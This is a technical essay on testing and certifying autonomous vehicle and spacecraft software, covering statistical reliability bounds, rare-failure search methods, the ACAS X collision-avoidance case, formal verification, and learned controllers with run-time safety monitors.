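All these calculations use only the test results as evidence. A team usually knows more, such as how its previous software performed or what it has proved about the code. With Bayesian statistics, the assessor can include this knowledge by stating a prior, a set of beliefs about the failure rate, before the campaign and updating it with the results.

Littlewood and Strigini used this approach in 1993 and found that it still didn't support the billion-hour claim. If an assessor starts with no useful knowledge and sees t hours without a failure, there is a 50:50 chance that the software will run for another t hours without failing. Even odds of surviving the next billion hours therefore require a billion hours of testing without a failure. To claim a million hours after testing for a thousand, the assessor must have more or less believed the million-hour claim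 before testing began.

A belief that strong is hard to justify. If a company's last ten projects all met their reliability target, the same sort of calculation gives a one-in-twelve chance that the next one won't, even if the projects are alike. A mathematical proof can show that code matches its specification, but it applies to a formal description of the system, which may not match the real world. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that combining these sources of evidence helps, but by much less than the several orders of magnitude required.

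Since then, researchers have developed conservative Bayesian inference for assessors who can defend only part of a prior. An assessor might be willing to say only "I am 90 per cent sure that this release fails less than once in 10,000 runs". The method gives the least favourable result across all priors consistent with that statement.

Suppose this assessor wants to be 95 per cent sure that the release's probability of failure per run is below 1 in 1,000. Under the most sceptical reading of the statement, there is a 90 per cent chance that this probability is exactly 1 in 10,000 and a 10 per cent chance that it is just above 1 in 1,000. The odds in favour of the release start at 9 to 1, and each clean run multiplies them by 0.9999 ÷ 0.999. They have to reach 19 to 1, which takes 830 clean runs, compared with 2,995 under the zero-failure rule.

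The number of runs saved depends entirely on what the assessor believes before testing. An assessor who is only 50 per cent sure beforehand needs 3,270 runs, more than with no prior at all, while one who is already 95 per cent sure needs none. By the same calculation, supporting a failure probability of one in a billion still takes about 830 million clean runs if the assessor starts out 90 per cent confident that the probability is no higher than one in ten billion, and it is difficult to imagine what evidence would justify that starting confidence.

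When prior evidence is weak, a conservative assessment can require many more runs. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, compare the conservative method with an ordinary Bayesian calculation that starts by treating every failure probability as equally likely. For three different reliability claims, the ordinary calculation requires 4,602 clean runs, while the conservative one, given only a rough outline of the same prior, requires between about 39,000 and 52,000. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, find that testing can be futile, because favourable results will eventually reduce the assessor's confidence if it was too low at the start and the tests may be correlated.

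A single failure can greatly reduce the confidence that a conservative assessment supports. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a monitor that can overrule a self-driving car. The monitor can fail by intervening when there is no danger or by missing a real one. If the log records only that one failure happened, the assessor can regain 95 per cent confidence after enough further successes. If the log also gives the type of failure, an assessor who has assumed only that the monitor is imperfect drops to zero confidence and never recovers. That assumption allows for the possibility that a good monitor would almost never make that type of mistake, so one example is enough to reject this monitor. Confidence can recover with the less detailed log only because the log omits the type of failure. When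 the type is known, the assessor needs evidence that even a good monitor sometimes makes each type of mistake.

Testing can support more modest claims. The software that shuts down Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor originally had to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) recount in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* that experts could not agree on whether the evidence supported this figure. A review of the whole plant found that no more than one failure in 1,000 demands was enough, partly because a simpler hardware system backed up the software. The regulators accepted that figure, and later statistical testing supported it with high confidence.

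In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014), Ashmore argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that they had never meant to set a universal limit. The limit depends on the system and on what evidence its makers can collect. A few lines of code that shut down a reactor are easier to test and prove than software that must navigate itself to an asteroid.

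### When more runs stop helping

Every bound so far applies to the missions that the simulator can represent. Let q be the chance that the real mission brings a situation outside the simulator, either because nobody modelled it or because the model is wrong there. Let f be the failure probability in all other situations. In the worst case the system fails whenever it meets something outside, so

total failure probability ≤ q + (1 − q) × f

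Simulated runs can reduce the bound on f. They leave q where it was. If q is 1 per cent and every run passes, the 3/n rule gives these figures at 95 per cent confidence:

| Clean runs | Bound on f | Bound on the total |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1.99% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1.10% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1.01% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 1.0003% |

The first 3,000 runs account for nearly all of the useful reduction in the bound, and the next 997,000 lower it by only about a tenth of a percentage point. Sampling methods that reach rare failures in fewer runs, such as the one in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026), reduce the computation needed to estimate f but don't change q either.

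This is an upper bound. The true figure may be much lower, because a well-designed spacecraft will survive many situations that nobody simulated. But a team that wants to claim less than 1 per cent needs evidence about those situations, which another million runs without a failure would not provide.

Bishop and colleagues reach the same formula from the assessor's side. If an expert believes that a system's failure probability is below y, but sees a chance x of being wrong, the most pessimistic failure probability consistent with that belief is x + y − xy. An expert who is 99 per cent sure that the probability is below one in 100,000 can therefore safely claim only about one in 100. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) argues more generally that an estimate of a very small risk is suspect if the chance of a flaw in the argument behind it is much larger than the estimate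 itself. Its test case is the Large Hadron Collider.

Finding a value for q is difficult. By the 3/n rule, a team would need about 300 real missions without an unmodelled situation to show that q is below 1 per cent. A fleet of cars can make that many trips in a day, but few spacecraft designs ever fly that many times. A single uneventful shadow flight like the one planned for Solo would provide very little evidence about q. For most spacecraft, the team has to estimate q by judgement, and can improve the estimate by checking the simulator against measurements and having outsiders look for missing conditions.

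### Recent proposals for quantified claims

He, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, want developers to prove that the remaining risk of a robot or vehicle is below a stated threshold, and then to lower the threshold step by step. They define this risk as the average failure rate over the scenarios the system will meet, weighted by how often each occurs. Their example thresholds range from one failure per 10,000 items for a robot that handles objects to one per billion flight hours for aircraft. They acknowledge that tests in a simulator can underestimate the risk, because its scenarios and physics differ from the real ones. They propose proving a bound that holds despite the difference, but such a proof needs a trustworthy description of the real distribution of scenarios, which the team behind a probe going somewhere new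 does not have.

Assumptions are easier to see in smaller proposals. *ScenicProver* (2025) presents a tool that calculates lower bounds on the probability that a system meets its specification, and the bounds depend on how many simulations the user runs. In one example, a drone must keep at least 1 metre from walls and the floor. The parameters include a sensor error of at most 0.3 metres under rated conditions and a navigation system rated for horizontal winds up to 6 metres per second. To rely on the result, an operator has to show that the wind on the day will stay within that rating.

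*CUBICS* (2026) replaces the single failure probability with a separate one for each kind of situation. If a lander fails 10 per cent of the time in deep shadow and never in sunlight, a campaign with 1 per cent of its landings in deep shadow will show a failure rate of 0.1 per cent. If the mission then moves to a site where half the possible landing spots are in deep shadow, the rate becomes 5 per cent, and a team with separate figures can calculate that without a new campaign. The team still has to know which situations to distinguish and how often each will arise, and it needs enough runs in each.

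Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, examined automatic emergency braking under ISO 21448, a standard for hazards that can arise even when nothing has broken. In their example, the system must not brake without cause more often than human drivers have rear-end collisions. The statistical test assumes that unwanted braking events are independent and occur at a constant average rate per kilometre. They then reviewed published methods for reducing how far test cars have to drive. Several looked promising, but all had gaps or other serious shortcomings, and none could fully replace testing on the road.

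## Searching for failures that random runs rarely hit

If a lander fails in one simulated mission per million, a campaign of 100,000 random runs has about a 90 per cent chance of containing no failures. The team can then use the zero-failure rule to put an upper bound on the failure rate, but it can't fix a failure it hasn't seen. To see one in a reasonable time, engineers have to choose inputs that make failure more likely instead of drawing them from their usual distributions.

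How to steer the search depends on its goal. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) distinguishes three tasks. Falsification is the search for any input that makes the system fail. Most-likely failure analysis is the search for the most probable failure under the assumed input distributions. Failure probability estimation is the calculation of how often failures occur, which a team needs if its requirement is statistical.

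The methods for these tasks can treat the flight software as a black box, meaning engineers set the inputs and watch the outcome without looking at the code. The methods therefore work on both hand-written rules and neural networks. Formal verification has a different purpose and involves reasoning about a mathematical model of the system.

| Question | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Can the system fail? | Falsification by optimisation | A failing run |
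| What is its likeliest failure? | Adaptive stress testing | A failing run with a relatively high probability |
| How often does it fail? | Importance sampling, subset simulation | An estimated failure probability |
| Can any input in the model make it fail? | Formal verification | A proof, a counterexample, or no answer |

*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) points out that a method for estimating the failure probability can also find failures and identify the most likely one, because it encounters failures as it runs. But a search that finds 20 failures in 100 attempts doesn't give a failure rate, because its inputs were chosen to cause failures.

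### Finding any failure

Falsification by optimisation needs a score for how close each run came to failing. If a lander must touch down at less than 2 metres per second, the score can be the margin below that limit, so a landing at 1.4 metres per second scores 0.6. The computer tries many inputs, keeps those with the smallest margins, alters them and runs them again. Suppose it finds that slightly low thrust cuts the margin to 0.4, and that adding an error in the altitude reading cuts it to 0.1. It then tries lower thrust and larger altitude errors until the margin reaches zero and the landing fails.

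Any general-purpose optimiser can search for these failures. *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* (2020) lists several that researchers have used, including genetic algorithms, which combine and mutate the inputs of the best runs, and surrogate models, which are fast approximations of the simulation that predict which inputs are worth simulating next.

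The search depends on the score to guide it. If the software fails only when two messages arrive in the same millisecond, every other run may look equally safe, and the optimiser will do no better than chance. It may also stop at a combination of inputs that will never occur, such as an engine at half thrust with an altimeter error of 100 metres, because the score doesn't account for how likely the inputs are. If the search finds nothing, the team can't apply the zero-failure rule to those runs.

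### Finding the likeliest failure

Adaptive stress testing brings probability into the search. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) uses reinforcement learning to train an agent that controls the surroundings rather than the vehicle. At each time step, the agent chooses disturbances, such as a gust of wind, a sensor error or a turn by another aircraft. The simulator then moves forward one step, and the software under test responds.

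The aim is to find the sequence of disturbances x₁, x₂, …, x_T that maximises

p(x₁) × p(x₂) × … × p(x_T), provided that the run ends in a failure

where each p is the probability (or, for continuous quantities, the probability density) of that disturbance in the current situation. The agent earns log p(x) at every step, and because logarithms turn products into sums, its total for these steps is the logarithm of the whole product. At the end of the run it receives a bonus if the system failed. Otherwise it loses points according to the miss distance, a measure of how far the run was from failure. If the bonus is large enough, the agent learns to cause a failure first and then looks for a likelier way to cause it.

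For example, a lander might crash after one large sensor error that has a probability of 1 in 10,000, or after three small errors in a row that each have a probability of 1 in 10. The three small errors are more likely, with a combined probability of 1 in 1,000, so the agent should choose them. An engineer writing test cases by hand might well think of the large error first.

Lee and colleagues' agent uses Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible disturbances and estimates the value of each branch by continuing from it at random. Most of its runs explore branches that have scored well, and some explore branches it has hardly tried. The software they tested was a compiled program that did not expose its internal state, so the agent chose seeds for the simulator's random number generator instead of disturbances directly. Replaying the same seeds reproduces the failure exactly,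 which helps engineers diagnose it.

### Importance sampling

To estimate a rate, engineers can make failures more common in the simulator and then correct for having done so. In importance sampling, they replace the true input distribution f with another distribution, g, that produces dangerous inputs more often. Each run gets a weight, w(x) = f(x) ÷ g(x). After n runs, the estimated failure probability is

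(1/n) × Σ w(xᵢ) I(xᵢ)

where I(xᵢ) is 1 if run i failed and 0 if it passed.

Suppose a valve sticks in one mission in a thousand, and the lander fails in one in a thousand of the missions where it sticks. The failure probability is one in a million, so 100,000 plain runs would produce 0.1 failures on average. The engineers instead make the valve stick in half the runs. About 50 of those 50,000 runs will fail. Each failed run has a weight of 0.001 ÷ 0.5, or 0.002, so the weighted total is 0.1, and dividing by 100,000 gives the correct one in a million. The typical error is about 14 per cent.

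A bad choice of g can give a wrong answer that looks precise. Suppose the lander also fails in one in 100,000 missions when the valve is working, for a reason nobody has thought of. The true failure probability is then about 11 in a million. If the engineers make the valve stick in 99.9 per cent of their 100,000 runs, only about 100 runs will have a working valve, and the chance that any of those fails is 0.1 per cent. The engineers will almost certainly get an estimate of about one in a million, with an apparent error of 10 per cent. Statisticians call the estimator unbiased because its average over many campaigns would be correct, but that doesn't help a team that runs only one. Very rarely, one of the 100 runs with a working valve would fail with a weight of 999 and push the estimate far too high, which offsets the usual underestimates in the average.

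Engineers can partly guard against this by drawing a fixed share of the runs from the true distribution, f. If half the runs come from f, no weight can exceed 2, and the campaign above has a 39 per cent chance of including at least one failure with a working valve. Engineers can also improve g in rounds. In the cross-entropy method, they run a batch, fit a new distribution to the runs that came closest to failure, and repeat.

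Weights make the usual confidence bounds invalid, because those assume that each run counts as exactly 0 or 1. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* derives a replacement that holds for a finite number of runs. With confidence 1 − β, the failure probability is at most

Z + √(2V ln(2/β) ÷ n) + 7W ln(2/β) ÷ (3(n − 1))

Here Z is the weighted estimate, V is the variance of the weighted results, and W is the largest possible weight. In a test on a simulated drone that had to stay within a range of heights, a million runs gave a bound of 0.0138. The standard bound from a million plain runs was 0.0143, and the true value, estimated from 100 million runs, was about 0.0137. The program that learned where failures occur missed some of them, but the bound remained valid because most runs came from the true distribution.

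The drone failed in more than 1 per cent of runs, and a car-braking example in the same work failed in just under 1 per cent. Plain sampling works well at these rates. The new bound can sharpen an estimate of a moderately rare failure, but it does not reduce the number of runs needed to certify a very rare one. At 95 per cent confidence, the last term of its formula is never less than about 8.6 ÷ n, so supporting a bound of one in a million takes at least 8.6 million runs even if none of them fails, compared with 3 million under the zero-failure rule.

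### Subset simulation

Subset simulation avoids having to choose g in advance. It treats a rare event as the last of a series of more common ones. To land at more than 2 metres per second, a lander must also land at more than 1.5, so

P(over 2) = P(over 1.5) × P(over 2, given over 1.5)

and the second factor can be split again in the same way.

*Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation* (Zuev, 2015) describes a procedure that starts with, say, 1,000 plain random runs, sorted by touchdown speed. If the fastest 100 exceeded 1.5 metres per second, that speed becomes the first threshold, and the chance of exceeding it is about 0.1. To get more runs above the threshold, the computer makes small random changes to the inputs of those 100 runs, tending to reject changes that lead to less probable values, and simulates the result. It keeps the new run if the landing is faster than 1.5 metres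 per second, and otherwise counts the old run again. Once it has 1,000 samples above the threshold, it uses the fastest 100 to set the next one. It continues until at least a tenth of the samples are failures, then multiplies the fractions from each stage together to estimate the chance of failure.

For plain sampling, the relative error (the standard deviation of the estimate divided by the true value) is

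√((1 − p) ÷ (np))

If p is one in a million, estimating it with an error of 10 per cent takes about 100 million runs. Subset simulation can reach one in a million through six levels, each with a probability of 0.1. With 1,000 samples per level, the formula gives an error of 9.5 per cent for each level. If the errors are independent, their squares add, so the combined error is about 23 per cent after some 6,000 runs.

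The samples are not independent, however, because each comes from a small change to an earlier one. *Rare Event Simulation* (2015) estimates that, for a failure probability of one in a million, subset simulation actually needs about 1/800 as many samples as plain sampling for the same error. The last two rows below use that ratio.

| Method | Runs | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 100 million | 10% |
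| Plain sampling | 18.5 million | 23% |
| Subset simulation, ignoring correlation | 6,000 | 23% |
| Subset simulation, allowing for correlation | 6,000 | about 46% |
| Subset simulation, allowing for correlation | 125,000 | 10% |

An estimate with an error of 46 per cent can still distinguish a failure probability of one in a million from one in 10,000. In one of Zuev's examples, the true failure probability was one in ten billion, and 9,100 runs gave an estimate of 1.58 in ten billion. Plain sampling with the same number of runs would almost certainly have given an estimate of zero.

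Like falsification, subset simulation needs a score that gets worse as a run approaches failure. If the score is touchdown speed and fast landings come mostly from low thrust, the samples will concentrate on low-thrust runs. They may then miss a separate failure in which the lander tips over after a gentle touchdown, since touchdown speed doesn't indicate that risk. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) combines subset simulation with importance sampling for systems with several failure regions. Zuev notes that engineers often use plain sampling to check other methods because it is very robust, though it takes a lot of computation.

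### Collision avoidance in aircraft

Large airliners carry a system that tracks nearby aircraft and, when a collision looks possible within a minute, instructs the pilots to climb, descend or level off. The established system, TCAS, follows hand-written rules. Its successor, ACAS X, looks up the current situation in a table of scores that a computer optimised in advance, and advises the manoeuvre with the best score. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes how engineers tested both systems and brought them through regulatory acceptance.

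The tests depend on an encounter model, which gives the probability of different ways two aircraft can approach each other. For the models developed before ACAS X, researchers used nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. One part of such a model draws the aircraft's starting positions and speeds, and another draws how they change from one time step to the next. The model preserves correlations between quantities, so aircraft at high altitude also tend to fly fast.

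A failure in these simulations is a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Katz and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than one in ten of these would be an actual collision. The main safety measure is the risk ratio, the probability of a near collision with the collision avoidance system divided by the probability without it. Simulations suggest that one such system, TCAS, reduces the risk of collision about eightfold if one aircraft has it, and about 62-fold if both have it and both crews follow its advice.

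Lee and colleagues report near-collision rates of 2.18 per 10,000 encounters with TCAS and 1.74 with ACAS X in one set of 5.96 million simulated encounters. In another set of 75.2 million, the rates were 4.36 and 3.63 respectively. Plain sampling is adequate for rates like these. If the 5.96 million encounters were independent random draws, the relative error of each rate would be about 3 per cent. But for a near-collision probability of one in a billion, Katz and colleagues say a reliable estimate takes billions of encounters. By Zuev's formula, a relative error of 10 per cent would take 100 billion.

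The developers also needed to know how the remaining near collisions happened. Lee and colleagues used adaptive stress testing on prototypes of ACAS X. They searched 100 starting situations with two aircraft, using 2,000 iterations for each, and found a near collision in 18. With three aircraft and 1,000 iterations, they found one in 25 of 100 situations. Plain sampling with the same computing time found none in the two-aircraft case. When a search found nothing, they couldn't tell whether the starting situation was safe or the search had missed a near collision.

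In several of the two-aircraft failures, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds a pilot takes to respond, so advice to climb sent the lower aircraft towards the other. One of the three-aircraft failures came from the messages that aircraft exchange in pairs to avoid choosing the same direction. An aircraft that receives conflicting messages from two others normally stays level while they go around it. Here, all three received conflicting messages and got the same instruction. The developers already knew about this problem and were working on it.

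Lee and colleagues also searched for encounters in which ACAS X failed and TCAS did not. From 2,700 starting situations, they found 28 near collisions. They found 39 when they searched for encounters in which TCAS failed and ACAS X did not. Engineers can use the same technique to compare a new release with the old one, because a release that is better overall can still be worse in some situations.

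ACAS X was tested in flight as well as in simulation. The team spent 15 months alternately evaluating the logic in simulation and changing it. It flew 279 scripted encounters with real aircraft and used the data to check and correct the simulator. A further nine months of flights across the United States showed that the traffic alerts and the tracking software needed changes. The US standards body RTCA accepted ACAS X in 2018. The current standard, DO-385A, includes the decision logic as computer code, and a separate order from the Federal Aviation Administration, TSO-C219, covers the equipment that manufacturers build from it.

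A team preparing a spacecraft for an asteroid mission can use the same search methods, but it has no data comparable to those radar tracks, so its ranking of failures by likelihood will be much less certain.

### Finding more than one kind of failure

A search can find one failure and still miss most of the others. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) warns that falsification tends to converge on a single failure, such as the most likely or the most severe. Engineers who fix that failure still know little about the rest.

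In *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025) trained a diffusion model to produce many different failures. Diffusion models, best known for making images, learn to turn random noise into realistic examples. This one produces sequences of sensor errors that might make a simulated self-driving car hit another car at a crossroads. The simulator runs a batch of these sequences, the model trains on the 10% that came closest to a collision, and the cycle repeats. The method needs no data from real accidents because the model learns from the simulated runs.

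To check the results, the researchers spent three weeks running plain simulations on a computer cluster. They trained a separate model for each of the four roads from which the other car could arrive:

| Other car's road | Collision rate, plain runs | Collision rate, diffusion model | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| South | 1.45 per million | 21.34% | 0.80 |
| North | 757 per million | 0.48% | 0.90 |
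| West | 21.7 per million | 0.94% | 0.43 |
| East | 92.5 per million | 1.60% | 0.78 |

On the south road, plain sampling needed 707 million runs to find 1,028 collisions. The diffusion model produced collisions about 147,000 times as often per run, while the cross-entropy method, which assumed the failures followed a bell curve, produced none. On the north road, the diffusion model produced collisions only about six times as often as plain sampling, and the cross-entropy method produced them more often, in 1.30 per cent of runs.

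Coverage measures how much of the variety among the real failures also appears among the generated ones, with 1 as the maximum. The score of 0.43 for the west road means the model missed much of that variety. The researchers could detect this only because they had already found 1,083 failures there in 50 million plain runs. A team that needs a generative model because plain sampling is too slow usually has no such collection for comparison. The model also generates failures without directly giving their overall rate. The failure rates in the study don't describe a real car, because the researchers set the sensor noise to produce a workable number of collisions.

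### Could the failures really happen?

A search program is rewarded for finding failures, even those caused by unrealistic parts of the simulator. Some of the near collisions that Lee and colleagues found required a pilot to fly level and then accelerate suddenly towards a passing aircraft. They judged this to be even rarer than their model predicted, partly because the simulator left out the warnings about nearby traffic that the real system gives pilots before any advice. Making ACAS X intervene earlier would have prevented some of these cases but caused more unnecessary alerts, so the developers had to judge whether the failures were worth fixing.

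Other searches produce situations that no vehicle could survive. In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), Li, Sifakis and colleagues argue that most test methods based on critical scenarios ignore what the tested car can physically do, and so reject good software. If another car cuts in 5 metres ahead and brakes hard, a crash may show only that the braking distance was longer than 5 metres. They recommend first working out whether any safe response exists.

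Li and colleagues tested eight open autopilots, and most violated at least one of two assumptions: that an autopilot that passes a hard test will pass an easier one of the same kind, and that a car able to complete a manoeuvre can also complete it from any point along the way. Engineers tend to make the first assumption, but a team that searches only the hardest cases with such software may miss failures in the easy ones.

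Restricting what the agent can do makes the failures it finds more believable. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026) tested a ship's collision-avoidance system by letting an agent control two other ships. In earlier work, agents steered continuously and could chase the ship under test. This agent could give each ship at most five new waypoints, with a turn of no more than 30 degrees at each, and both ships had to keep moving towards their destinations. The best agent caused a collision with the ship under test in 68 of 100 traffic cases. But the researchers still rewarded the agent for steering onto an interception course, which ordinary ships try to avoid. The 68 collisions give the developers cases to study, but the collision rate in normal traffic could be far lower.

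No search can find a failure that the simulator can't represent. In the ACAS X experiments, the sensors had no noise and the pilots always obeyed the advice after a fixed delay, so the search could not have found a near collision caused by a noisy sensor or by a crew that ignored the system. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after one crew followed an air traffic controller's instruction that conflicted with TCAS.

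### What a proof adds

Formal verification covers every possible case within a mathematical model, including cases that no sampling method would reach. The model describes the system and its surroundings in precise rules, and a program either checks all the reachable states or constructs a proof that none of them breaks the requirement. If the program finds a violation, it can often provide the exact sequence of events that led to it. If a theorem prover finds neither a proof nor a violation, it remains unknown whether the model meets the requirement.

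Formal verification becomes harder as a system grows because each additional variable multiplies the number of states, so engineers often have to simplify the model or verify only part of the system. Researchers have applied several formal methods to collision avoidance. Other researchers compressed the ACAS X table into neural networks, which made it possible to check properties such as whether a network always advises climbing when both aircraft are flying level and the other aircraft is below. Proving such a property does not prove that the aircraft will never collide, because that also depends on the pilots, the sensors and the other aircraft.

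For some simple spacecraft manoeuvres, engineers can calculate a probability exactly instead of estimating it from random simulations. In *A Formal Approach to Verification and Validation of Guidance, Navigation, and Control*, Crane, Westphal and colleagues calculated the probability that a satellite approaching another from about 2 kilometres away would be inside a particular 10-metre box after 2,110 seconds. The calculation took about 7 seconds and gave 63.94 per cent. A Monte Carlo simulation with 1,500 runs took 2.8 hours and gave 63.87 per cent, with a margin of error of 2.4 percentage points.

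They then added the requirement that the satellite stay within a safe region on the way to a smaller box. The calculation gave a probability of success of 87.52 per cent, and the simulation gave 92.40, with a margin of 1.3 points. The calculated figure was lower because this version of the method uses approximations that always underestimate the probability. Underestimating is safer than overestimating, but it could lead a team to reject an acceptable manoeuvre. The calculation took 8 minutes, compared with 82 for the simulation.

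Both calculations require the satellite's motion to follow linear equations and the disturbances to follow a normal distribution. Those are reasonable approximations for two satellites drifting close together, but they do not hold for a lander that switches between control modes, runs its engine at its thrust limit and changes course when a camera detects a boulder. The lander's team would have to simplify the problem considerably or go back to simulation.

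## Testing decision logic that was learned from data

Simulation campaigns and failure searches work on both neural networks and hand-written rules. Engineers can also learn a lot about hand-written rules by reading the code, but they learn very little about a network that way.

*LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) describes a small neural network that the University of Würzburg built to point InnoCube, a 4.2-kilogram satellite. Once a second, the network receives 39 numbers, such as the pointing error and the speeds of the reaction wheels, and returns a torque command for each of the three wheels. It has three hidden layers of 64 units each and roughly 11,000 weights.

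InnoCube must not turn faster than 20 degrees per second. In a rule-based controller, an engineer could find and test the line that enforces this limit, but the network has no such line. Its training penalised fast turns, which changed many weights a little.

Code coverage, the share of a program's lines that its tests have executed, is also much less useful here. In rule-based software, a line that no test has executed indicates an untested case. But every input to a network like this one goes through the same multiplications and additions, so a single test gives complete coverage.

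A small change in a network's input can sharply change its output, and nobody knows where this happens. If a rule switches to safe mode at 20 per cent battery charge, engineers know where the behaviour changes and can test at 19 and 21 per cent. Trying ten values of each of the network's 39 inputs in every combination would take 10^39 tests.

A policy can also score well in training by exploiting mistakes in the simulator or the scoring. For example, if the simulated wheels respond instantly, training may produce a policy that reverses them every second, which real wheels may not be able to do. When Djebko and colleagues added a penalty for fast rotation, they also penalised sudden jumps between commands to prevent this kind of shortcut.

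A system that learns can fail because of an ordinary coding bug rather than its weights. In *Hybrid Decompositional Verification for Discovering Failures in Adaptive Flight Control Systems*, Thompson, Davies and Gundy-Burlet (2010) tested an experimental aircraft controller whose networks kept learning in flight. Slightly over half of 487 random simulation runs produced invalid numbers, and none did when the networks were removed. The runs linked the failures to one setting of the roll controller but did not reveal the cause. The engineers then recorded the inputs at the moment one network's output became invalid and gave them to a formal verification program, which traced the failure to code that passed a value to an exponential function without checking its size. Thompson and colleagues also doubted that certification based on how developers had written the software would give enough assurance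 for systems that learn.

### Separate simulators for training and testing

If a policy exploits an error in its training simulator, the exploit will look like a success in tests run in that simulator. The US Naval Research Laboratory used two simulators for Astrobee, a cube-shaped robot about 30 centimetres wide that uses electric fans to fly around inside the International Space Station. Chapin, Stewart and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Planning In-space Assembly Reinforcement-learning free-flYer (APIARY)*, trained a network in Nvidia's Isaac Lab to replace the robot's standard controller. They then tested it in NASA's Astrobee simulator and on a real robot that floated on air bearings over a granite table.

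The team had copied the model of the robot, including its mass, from NASA's simulator into Isaac Lab, so the two simulators were not fully independent and a wrong value would have appeared in both. The granite table could have exposed such an error, but only for movements in one plane.

Test scenarios need the same separation. The team's procedure allowed retraining after disappointing tests in the simulator or on hardware. This is a sensible way to develop a policy, but each round fits the policy more closely to those tests. The final measurement should use scenarios that were not used in any earlier round.

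### Randomising the physics

In domain randomisation, the simulator changes its physics from one training run to the next, so the network can't rely on one exact version. For InnoCube, Djebko and colleagues varied the satellite's resistance to turning by up to 15 per cent on each axis. They measured the sensors' noise in a vacuum chamber and made the simulated noise 20 per cent larger.

They also assumed that InnoCube's electromagnets would cancel the satellite's own magnetism with an error of up to 25 per cent. The project planned to use two sets of electromagnets but dropped the necessary software update for safety reasons. The error with one set was still within that range, so the network needed no further training.

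Too much variation at the start can prevent a network from learning. In *Crossing the Sim2Real Gap Between Simulation and Ground Testing to Space Deployment*, Stewart, Chapin and colleagues (2025) trained Astrobee's network on 10,000 simulated robots at once. Each robot began with a simple half-metre move and progressed through up to 22 levels, with increasing variation in the target, the orientation and the robot's mass. They compared the resulting policy with one that faced the full range of targets from the start. A run succeeded if the robot ended within 10 centimetres and 20 degrees of its target.

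| Variation in mass during the test | Trained without levels | Trained with levels (flown) | Trained with levels and more mass variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.8% | 92.0% | 95.4% |
| Up to 2 kg | 9.7% | 91.9% | 94.3% |
| Up to 9.1 kg | 8.9% | 89.2% | 92.1% |

These rates come from the simulator used to train the policies, where good results are easiest to achieve. Even there, the flown policy missed about 8 targets in 100. If its eight manoeuvres on the station had been as hard as the simulated ones, it would have had a 51 per cent chance of completing them all.

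The rates are also averages, so a team needs to measure performance in each part of the operating domain, especially the parts it expects to use. Stewart and colleagues tested the robot on the granite table with and without its arm because they didn't know whether the robot on the station would be carrying a payload.

The operating domain can change after training, too. InnoCube's operators tightened its safety limits shortly after the first network was on board. The team had trained that network without any limit on rotation, so they trained it further, for a billion simulated time steps, with the new limits.

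### Running the network on flight hardware

A network that runs on a workstation may be too large or too slow for a flight computer. InnoCube's network takes about 38 milliseconds to calculate a command, which is fast enough for a controller that acts once a second. Astrobee's had to fit in less than 1 megabyte of memory.

Hardware tests also cover the software that loads the network and passes data to it. Advanced Space sent CAPSTONE a network that plans manoeuvres, and its first test failed because of an incorrect file path. In the second test, the network planned a manoeuvre that passed a separate on-board check.

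Most published research stops well before this stage. In *Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy*, Lu, Geng and colleagues (2026) reviewed 203 papers and sorted them by main form of testing. They put 131 in a category made up mostly of simplified or unspecified simulations. Five papers described hardware-in-the-loop tests in which the hardware's response fed back to the controller. Only three reported learned control in orbit, and two covered the same flight. An earlier attempt on the European satellite OPS-SAT tested the software and its interfaces, but the learned controller never steered the satellite.

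### A simple controller behind the learned one

Engineers can restrict a network's choices to limit the damage a bad one can do. In *Toward Trusted Onboard Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Whitney and Melville (2025) developed a network for a small satellite. The network issues high-level commands instead of controlling each device. If the list is short, a team can test every command in advance, though not every order in which the network might issue them.

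Engineers can also add a run-time guard, which checks the network's commands during operation and can overrule them. A common design is the Simplex architecture, which engineers first proposed for trying out new controllers on safety-critical systems. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), it has a high-performance controller that engineers do not fully trust, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that chooses between them. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes the safe controller in Auto GCAS, a system that keeps aircraft from hitting the ground. That controller performs one predefined manoeuvre, in which it rolls the aircraft and pulls up.

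*A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives a simple form of the monitor's rule. At each step, the monitor predicts the state the network's command would lead to. If that state is safe, the monitor lets the command through. Otherwise, it replaces the command with the backup's.

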